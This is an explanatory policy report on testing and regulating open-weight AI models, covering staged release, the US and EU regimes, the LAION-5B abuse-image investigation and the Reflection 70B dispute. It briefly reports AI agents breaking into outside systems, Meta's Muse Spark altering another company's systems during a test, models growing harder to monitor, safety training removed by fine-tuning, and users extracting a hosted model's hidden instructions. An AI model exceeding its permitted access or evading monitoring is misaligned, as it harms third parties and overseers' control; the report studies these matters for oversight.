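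DeepLearning.AI's article sided with Z.ai and suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because K3 had not completed any exploits in the government tests. K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark. The article also contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep that requirement indefinitely, but Z.ai gave up the option on August 28.

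### Whether the US programme should cover open models

Meanwhile, the US government was setting up its own pre-release tests. By May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models early, and the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a wider voluntary programme, and on August 4 officials described the programme to companies at the White House.

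Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers can submit a model for a 30-day government review before release. During the review, they must store the model securely, limit which employees can use it and keep detailed access logs. The programme covers only closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define either condition. Under its terms, nothing in the programme restricts open models after release.

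On August 5, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

The White House had still not published the programme's rules in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By early December it had published no text extending the programme to open models. On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked Congress to preserve that access, citing lower costs for companies across the economy.

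A practical argument for the exclusion is that a voluntary American programme would not reach the developers of many of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Chinese companies have less reason than American ones to seek the US government's approval. If only American developers submitted their open models, they might lose a month to Chinese rivals. Officials also wanted to encourage American open models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross praised them and warned that formal regulation would strangle innovation.

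This argument is weaker for American open models, which a voluntary programme can reach. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, which is closed, a set-up mistake by the testing company Irregular let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that wider access is no reason to exempt the new version from review.

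Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further). His answer is only partly convincing, since the company that hosts a closed model can detect such attempts and close the account. A stronger answer is that the objection applies only to tests of safeguards. A test of what the model can do without its safeguards, like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because attackers will be able to download the open model and remove its safeguards.

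MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. Critics think a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because copies spread around the world within minutes. He replies that most people get large models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. That answer is reasonable for K3, which needs at least ten expensive processors, but less convincing for models that people can compress. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, which two H200 processors can provide. Fitting its roughly 750 billion weights into that space means storing them at little more than 2 bits each, which may make the model less capable. MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China to deal with developers and users outside American jurisdiction.

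### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a few people access first and more people later. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models with moderate risk in their November 2026 framework. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai, so Z.ai helped write guidance that presents its own release as an example to follow.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

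- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model to cause harm.
- Yellow: the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. It might admit vetted researchers and auditors first, or offer a hosted copy while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the developer should suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

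Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a model belongs in a higher zone if it is more capable, if more people could misuse it, or if it will run in places that nobody monitors. It belongs in a lower zone if society is better prepared to resist the harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh these factors together but give no formula, so two developers could follow the framework honestly and still put the same model in different zones. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

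Delaying the publication of a yellow model's weights reduces the risk only if something changes before they come out. For example, testers might find a reason to cancel, the developer might remove a dangerous ability, or defenders might fix their systems. A developer should therefore decide in advance what has to happen before it publishes, instead of only setting a date. Z.ai announced a period of roughly two weeks at the start and kept to it.

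Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's own post of August 14, written before the two weeks of testing had taken place. The post shows what Z.ai intended, but not what the partners found or whether Z.ai acted on those findings.

The framework sets a higher standard for testing than either release is known to have met. Tse and colleagues call for auditors to have full access to the weights and internal activations before publication, and consider retraining the model for harmful purposes a necessary test. The institutes that tested K3 apparently had no such access. Z.ai's partners may have had it, but the company has not published their results. Auditors with full access would need good security, because a leak could make the weights public before the developer had decided whether to release them. This favours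 large organisations over small nonprofits.

### Who chooses the testers

A developer that picks its own testers can leave out the people most likely to object. SaferAI had published a critical evaluation of GLM-5.2 the same month without Z.ai's help, and a company in Z.ai's position has little incentive to invite such a group. The developer may also choose testers with too narrow a range of skills. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did, but reports on GLM-5.3's two-week test mention only security partners, who would not normally test for this.

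People who must defend against a model also need time to prepare. Z.ai's scanning programme gave maintainers of open-source software a way to find flaws before attackers did, but hospitals and small companies that only use the software had to wait for the maintainers to fix it. Maintainers outside China may hesitate to rely on a Chinese company for warnings about their code.

The US programme has a similar problem. Its rules are available only to participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group. Some "trusted partners" will get early access to the models, but Axios could not establish who they are or whether foreign governments can qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

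The choice of testers was more open for K3 because Moonshot put the model online before publishing the weights. For 11 days, customers could test the hosted copy without Moonshot selecting them as partners, but they could not retrain the model or look inside it. A developer could combine this early customer access with full access for a few auditors chosen by an outside body, and let the auditors publish their findings before the weights come out. The developer could still ignore the findings, but customers and governments would know if it did.

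## What the EU AI Act lets regulators, downstream developers and the public demand

The European Union's AI Office can, at least on paper, make a developer hold back a model's weights, which the British and American institutes that tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 had no power to do. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. These models can do many kinds of task and end up in many products. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market the model's "provider", wherever the company is based.

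The AI Office can ask for the training records and internal test results that people who download a model never see. Everyone else has much narrower rights under the Act, and many people who test open models have none.

### What an open licence changes

The current text of the main rule, the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from writing guidance for companies that build on the models. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

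| Duty of the provider | Free and open-source licence | Other licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document training, testing and results for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
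| Test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The training summary is the only item that every provider must publish. It should help show what kinds of data went into a model, but is unlikely to reveal whether the data included a particular exam question.

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model, but does not have to publish the training data. inno3's *Open source and AI* criticises this definition as minimal and warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting what people may do with it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address part of this problem by excluding licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to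 sign a separate agreement.

GLM-5.2's MIT licence meets this standard. The licences of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 probably don't, because they set conditions for large hosting companies. Z.ai presented its condition as a security measure, but may have lost the exemption because of it.

### The systemic-risk threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, such as additions or multiplications. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

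A common rule of thumb puts the training compute C at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights active at a time and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it reaches the threshold at

D = 10^25 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13,

or about 16 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which would bring the figure down somewhat. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so someone who has downloaded K3 can count its weights but can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. The AI Office can ask.

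Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* confirms that providers of open models with systemic risk must meet all their obligations under the Act. One reason, given in the Act's preamble, is that it may be harder to make a model comply after an open release. Another is that the exemption for other open models rests on the idea that publication makes a model transparent, but published weights don't come with the developer's risk assessment.

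Much still depends on what providers report about themselves. In November 2026, several civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### What the AI Office can find out and order

The AI Office's powers add most to a download when the question concerns the company rather than the published file.

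| Power | What it adds to the downloaded weights |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Training records, internal test results, the developer's account of its safeguards |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Unreleased versions, source code, the filters and servers behind a hosted copy |
| Order measures (Article 93) | No new evidence, but the developer may have to reduce a risk or withdraw the model |
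| Impose fines (Article 101) | A reason to answer, and to answer truthfully |

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation described above and anything else it needs to judge whether a provider is complying with the Act. It could ask Moonshot where K3's training data came from. The answer would be relevant to the American accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on other companies' models, although the Commission could request it only to enforce the Act.

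Even with every training record, the AI Office couldn't prove that the records belong to the model simply by repeating the training. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that running the same training twice on the same data produces different weights, and that very few organisations could afford to repeat it. The Office could instead look for contradictions between documents or have experts retrain part of the model, and a provider that lies risks a fine.

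Nobody can get incident reports from the weights either. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without waiting for a request. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

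The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Article 92* allows this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added detailed rules in July 2026. Access can include weights, source code and the hosting infrastructure, and can go beyond what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record its tests, to keep the test questions private.

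When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but can't choose the testers the way Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. The Commission told the German news site Heise that in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. This may be the most valuable power for open-weight models, since it could work before anyone has a copy. The Commission needs evidence of danger and must also find, at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act. It would have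 to act quickly too, since Moonshot, for example, published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The 3% figure is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a small laboratory could be fined a larger share of its turnover than a large company.

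### The first requests

The AI Office first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first use to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he was well placed to see the requests. The AI Office called them "simple" requests, though a model provider has to answer a request under Article 91.

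Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but the Commission did not publish the list, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot or Z.ai had to answer.

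The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' break-ins insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. By late November the Commission had sent both companies requests for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

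No fine, compulsory evaluation or recall had become public by early December. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November were still urging the Commission to go beyond requests for information. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Meanwhile, two EU bodies were testing Chinese open-weight models without using these powers. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed the tests in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The JRC ran the models on its own secure machines and did not negotiate special access with the developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a Politico report. It was comparing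 the models' abilities, limits and risks with those of American and European models. Such tests could give the AI Office grounds to question a developer more closely, since the developer's own risk assessment ought to include any dangerous ability found in the weights.

### What the Code of Practice asks of signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show some other way of meeting them.

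For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety and security chapter goes further than the Act's requirement to evaluate the model. Signatories must arrange tests by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A signatory that found none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage of experts is a real problem, but this exception also gives a company some room to decide that nobody suitable is available.

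After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules and publish what they find. This promise resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it may not help someone like Ajay Agarwal, who tests models through an ordinary account.

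The Code treats a public download as one acceptable way of giving evaluators access. Providers have to consider their release plans when choosing safeguards, and those safeguards should withstand attempts to train them away. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed that refusals in an open-weight model can't be expected to withstand such attempts, so a developer would have to rely on the model lacking the dangerous ability. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code puts more weight on protection before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users when models are open.

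Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which all publish some open-weight models, have signed the Code, as have Amazon and Anthropic. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's company X signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta didn't sign. Chinese providers haven't signed either, according to Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*, a Turkish news report. If that is right, the Code's commitments to outside evaluators don't cover Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek or Qwen, which include the most capable open models that outsiders have tested.

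### Who can complain, and about what

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has the clearest right to complain. Under Article 89, it can send the Commission a complaint that sets out the facts and names the rules it thinks the model's provider broke. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them without a decision against the provider, it must first hear the company's views.

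| Who | Route | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build AI systems on the model | Complaint to the Commission (Article 89) | The model provider's duties |
| The scientific panel | Formal alert to the AI Office (Article 90) | A concrete EU-wide risk, or a model that meets the systemic-risk criteria |
| Staff and contractors of providers | Anonymous whistleblower tool | Suspected breaches they know about from the inside |
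| Any person or organisation | Complaint to the responsible authority (Article 85) | An AI system, not the model provider's duties |

The scientific panel is made up of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert from the panel can lead to an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, so the experts can follow up a worrying test result that they can't explain from the weights.

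The public can complain about AI systems, the finished products built around models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's own complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers. Someone could complain about a bank's chatbot that runs on K3, usually to a national authority, but not about Moonshot's failure to test K3. If Moonshot ran the chatbot itself, the complaint would go to the AI Office, which oversees systems built by the same company as the model.

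Even for AI systems, people have to point to a rule that already applies, and most rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Some national authorities were also slow to start. By March 2026, only eight member states had given the Commission a point of contact, according to 高.

Independent researchers, nonprofits and ordinary users have no formal way to complain about a model provider unless they also build a product on the model or work for the company. SaferAI, for example, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks, but the group has no right to a decision from the Commission. It can publish the result, write to the AI Office or try to persuade the scientific panel, but neither the office nor the panel has to act. Many of the people best placed to find faults in open weights are in this position.

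### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A downstream developer takes on a provider's duties if it changes a model enough. The Commission's guidelines put the threshold for the change at one third of the computing power used to train the original, as BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, it can use a third of the Act's threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The new provider must document its own changes, but not the model's whole history.

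Very few modifications come close to the computing-power threshold. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat with a tiny fraction of the computing power that Meta used to train the model. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result will therefore almost never become a provider under this rule. The rule makes sense for judging who has built something new, but computing power is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a change makes a model.

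### A model from outside the EU

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, and plans to put the weights on Hugging Face. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it will pass the threshold, which could be well before release. It also has to appoint a representative in the EU, assess the model's risks and keep technical documentation, even if the licence is fully open.

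The AI Office can demand this documentation from the company or its representative. It can ask how the company estimated the risks, what its internal tests found and whether outside evaluators took part. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can insist on testing the model, including versions the company never meant to publish. If the company appears to be breaking the Act and the danger is urgent, the Commission can order it to keep the model off the EU market.

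Suppose the company publishes anyway. A German firm builds the model into customer-service software, and a Spanish firm retrains it for legal work. The German firm can complain to the Commission if the developer gave it no useful documentation. The Spanish firm becomes a provider only if its retraining takes more than 10^25 operations, a third of the amount used to train the original model. The AI Office can't use its powers over model providers to make either firm hand over records of how it uses the model, though national authorities can investigate the products.

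The Singaporean company might try to avoid all this by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European firm that then built the model into a product for the EU market would count as the model's provider. It could hardly fulfil the duties that follow, because it would have none of the training records. Licence terms also do little to stop determined users. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

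If the company ignores the AI Office, a fine may be hard to collect unless the company has money or business in Europe. If it cooperates, it can take down the official files, shut off its own hosted copy and warn the firms it knows about. Such a recall would slow the model's spread, but the German firm could keep running its copy unless a national authority found that the product itself broke the law.

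## Child-protection groups examine LAION-5B and image generators

In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The researchers could check the dataset without asking anyone for training records because LAION, the German nonprofit behind it, had put the whole list of images online. They did not need the weights of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators trained on parts of that list, although anyone could download them.

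David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, said the analysis was possible only because the training data was public. With only the weights, his team could have studied the models' output but not listed the illegal images in the training data.

The investigation found a problem that LAION's own filters had missed. But child-protection groups face a legal obstacle to testing the image generators themselves, even when they can download the weights.

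### Searching without viewing the images

LAION-5B has about 5.8 billion entries and contains no pictures. Each entry gives an image's web address, its caption and a few automatic estimates, such as how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. A developer who wants to train a model downloads the pictures from those addresses. Thiel's team could not safely do the same, because possessing abuse images can be a crime even for researchers. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about the method, which went roughly as follows:

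1. The team used the captions and LAION's automatic estimates to pick out the entries most likely to be illegal.
2. It sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and computes a fingerprint. PhotoDNA compares this with the fingerprints of known abuse images, and can find a match even if someone has slightly altered the picture.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity with legal permission to view the material, checked the matches and weeded out false alarms.
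4. The team looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. It also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to look for abuse images that no database yet contained, and C3P reviewed the likeliest.
5. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplied a list of exact fingerprints, which the team compared with fingerprints already in the dataset.

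Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five addresses a second by default. At that rate, checking the full dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the search had to be narrowed. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the first pass produced only 27 matches in one segment of the dataset, so most of the later finds depended on the wider search.

### What the counts cover

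*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, along with new ones that outside bodies then verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008. The confirmed images make up less than one in five million of the dataset's entries.

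The real number was probably higher, because about 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. Developers who had downloaded the pictures earlier may have trained on images the team could not check. Thiel's gut feeling was that the dataset might have held two to five times the number the team found.

The investigation provides strong evidence about what was in the training data, but much weaker evidence about why the models could produce abuse images. In a passage of his report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel writes that the images probably had some influence on the models, but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. Removing all 1,008 images would therefore not have made Stable Diffusion safe. Thiel was more worried about repeated copies of the same picture, which could reinforce the likeness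 of a particular victim.

LAION had tried to keep abuse images out of the dataset with keywords and an automatic classifier. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense, since people who post such images rarely label them with legal terms such as "underage". He said that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION had the technical skill, but it lacked the lists of digital fingerprints that child-protection bodies keep to identify known images.

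### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally warn an organisation before they tell the press. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team did report the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which could get the images themselves removed.

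Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a public dataset. If LAION had deleted only the illegal entries, that comparison would have produced a list of abuse images. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries, of which 2,236 (about one in 29,000) were suspect. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, along with a stricter version that leaves out most sexual content.

The British Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), C3P and Stanford helped LAION find and remove suspect links. LAION matched its entries against more than 16 million fingerprints from IWF and C3P, plus a smaller list from Thiel, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that might expose private information about children, and LAION removed those too, although they led to no illegal images.

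LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands. But the figure is an upper limit only for images on its partners' lists. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone changes the image at all, and no list includes an abuse image that nobody has reported. LAION matched 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints on Thiel's own list and does not explain why the rest failed to match.

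The new dataset also did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that people had trained many of them further to produce explicit images. He told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering such versions for download. By the end of December 2023, he knew of no platform that had removed any.

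Thiel thought that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were somewhat better, but that their developers had disclosed less about the training data. This makes the Stanford investigation harder to repeat. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported a finding similar to Stanford's in another open dataset.

### Why downloading a model does not bring the right to test it

In Britain it is a crime to create a child sexual abuse image, including with AI, so a tester who checks whether a model will produce one may commit the offence if it does. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this. Developers therefore cannot easily tell when a safeguard fails or whether a fix has worked.

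Stanford's method does not avoid this problem, because it relied on images that already existed. Microsoft's service could fetch the images in LAION-5B, and C3P could look at them. To test an image generator, the tester has to make the images first.

Evaluators of other dangers can often use harmless stand-ins. OpenAI, for example, retrained gpt-oss to be harmful and measured its biology skills without anyone making a pathogen. But when an image generator produces child abuse images, the images themselves are illegal. Retraining a generator to create them would fall under a new British offence, which covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a model and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

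Child-protection groups therefore still need the state's permission to test whether an open-weight model can generate abuse images, even though they don't need the developer's. They can study the model's documentation and any public training data without generating images, but this gives only indirect evidence of whether the safeguards work.

### Britain's authorised testers

On November 12, 2025, the UK government (2025) announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as IWF as authorised testers. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers could also authorise civil servants, and all authorised testers would have a defence against specified offences they might otherwise commit during their work. They could test whether a model can produce illegal images, or investigate whether someone has adapted it to do so.

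The defence covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as well as images of children. Hanson adds in the letter that testers could check whether a model gives advice on grooming children, so the measure is also relevant to language models.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation and can change, suspend or withdraw it. They can charge testers a fee to cover the cost of approving and monitoring them, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The memorandum does not set out the conditions, such as how testers must store or destroy the images a model produces. These details will largely decide which groups can take part, since a small charity may not be able to afford secure facilities and support for staff who view the images.

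The measure became law on April 29, 2026, when the Crime and Policing Bill received Royal Assent (Kingsley Napley, 2026). Before anyone can test, ministers must create the defence through regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorise each tester. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes this power but mentions no regulations or authorised testers. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* showed that the new offence covering image generators was also not yet in force in England and Wales.

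### Models with foreign or anonymous developers

The defence protects the tester, whoever developed the model. Once authorised, IWF could download an open model from China, or one posted anonymously on a forum, and test it without contacting anyone. According to the factsheet, the power could also let organisations possess models that offenders have adapted. This matters most for models whose developers are unknown, since there is no one to invite outsiders to test them.

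But authorised testers cannot make a foreign developer hand over its weights early. The government presented the measure as a way to make models safe before release, which is realistic for a British company that wants help. Testers would be able to test most foreign open models only after publication, but they could still warn the websites that offer the models and the companies that host them.

The power also does not require anyone to test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed an amendment, set out in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, to make online services assess the risk that people would use them to create abuse images. Services already regulated under the Online Safety Act would have two working days to report a risk to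 Ofcom, the British regulator. This duty would apply to a company that hosts an image generator, but not to someone running a private copy at home.

### The United States and the European Union

The British defence covers offences under British law, so it would not protect an American or European group working in its own country. A British tester who rented processors abroad would also have to consider the law there.

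In 2023, Thiel said that US law did not allow researchers to search for child abuse material and required them to report any they came across. He was unsure how the law treated someone who had unknowingly stored a thousand illegal images among billions of others, because lawmakers had more deliberate conduct in mind. His team's method allowed it to examine a dataset legally, but he did not describe an equivalent for testing an image generator.

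In March 2026, while EU lawmakers were still debating which AI-generated images should be illegal, the Internet Watch Foundation urged them to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in all its forms (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*). Such a ban would make it easier to prosecute offenders, but without an exception for testers it would also make safety testing riskier. The AI Office can appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but that does not permit a charity to generate abuse images on its own initiative.

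### What the Internet Watch Foundation can count

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) examine what offenders have already made, which gives them evidence about real use that no model test could provide. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and that open-source video models became much more widely available that year.

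If both counts use the same definitions, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600, and videos account for all of the growth. The drop would not prove that offenders made fewer still images. IWF points out that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The figures show that the material exists and that AI video has become a serious problem, but they cannot measure how much is in circulation. Analysts may never see images that offenders keep on their own computers.

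Tracing an image to a particular model is harder than counting images. An image usually carries no reliable record of the software that made it, and people can delete any labels. Thousands of models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their output may look alike. If offenders run the model on a private computer, no host has a record of their requests. Thiel, who knew these models well, said only that several cases of pupils making explicit images of their classmates "appear to be" the work of models derived from Stable Diffusion.

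Without knowing which model made an image, the IWF cannot determine how much harm one developer's release has caused, or whether better safeguards in that model would have prevented it. Authorised testing could help by showing which models can produce such images, but it would not show which ones offenders used.

Investigators sometimes learn about the tools without having to work backwards from the images. In March 2023, IWF found a guide that offenders were sharing on dark web forums, which named the mainstream image generator they were using. It also found adapted models directly, through a web page that linked to them. The government's factsheet says these models featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

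## Users check whether a model is the one that was announced

People who download a model or pay for a hosted copy usually assume it is the one whose test results the developer announced. In September 2024 and again in April 2025, users of a prominent open-weight model found that this assumption was doubtful or wrong. Both times, they could compare the developer's claims with the published weights.

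### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small American company OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, a retrained version of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. He called it the best open model in the world. It was supposed to notice and correct its own mistakes while answering. The start-up Glaive had supplied the training data, and The Decoder (2024) reported that OthersideAI had checked for overlap with the benchmarks. That check could detect contamination but could not confirm that the uploaded files were the model that had produced the scores.

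Other people downloaded the weights, ran the benchmarks and got lower scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that the downloaded model did worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer suggested that the upload had corrupted the weights, according to *Reflection 70B*, an account of the episode. Artificial Analysis then got access to a privately hosted version, which did better but still fell short of the claims.

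Users began to ask what the hosted version was. In *Report*, a complaint on the model's Hugging Face page, a user named gileneo said the benchmark results were not real. Someone replied that he had run the downloaded model and could not reproduce any of the answers people attributed to the hosted version, which made him doubt the accusers. Another user concluded instead that the hosted version must be a different model. In a second thread opened by gileneo, a user claimed that the hosted version was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He cited hidden instructions that people had got it to reveal, and the way it split text into tokens. Companies split text differently, so if a user limits an answer to ten tokens, the point where it stops is a clue to whose model wrote it.

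The mismatch alone could not settle the argument, because a damaged upload or different settings would also have produced different answers. The user who tried the download also had trouble with his set-up, because the model's conversation format did not work with the standard benchmark software.

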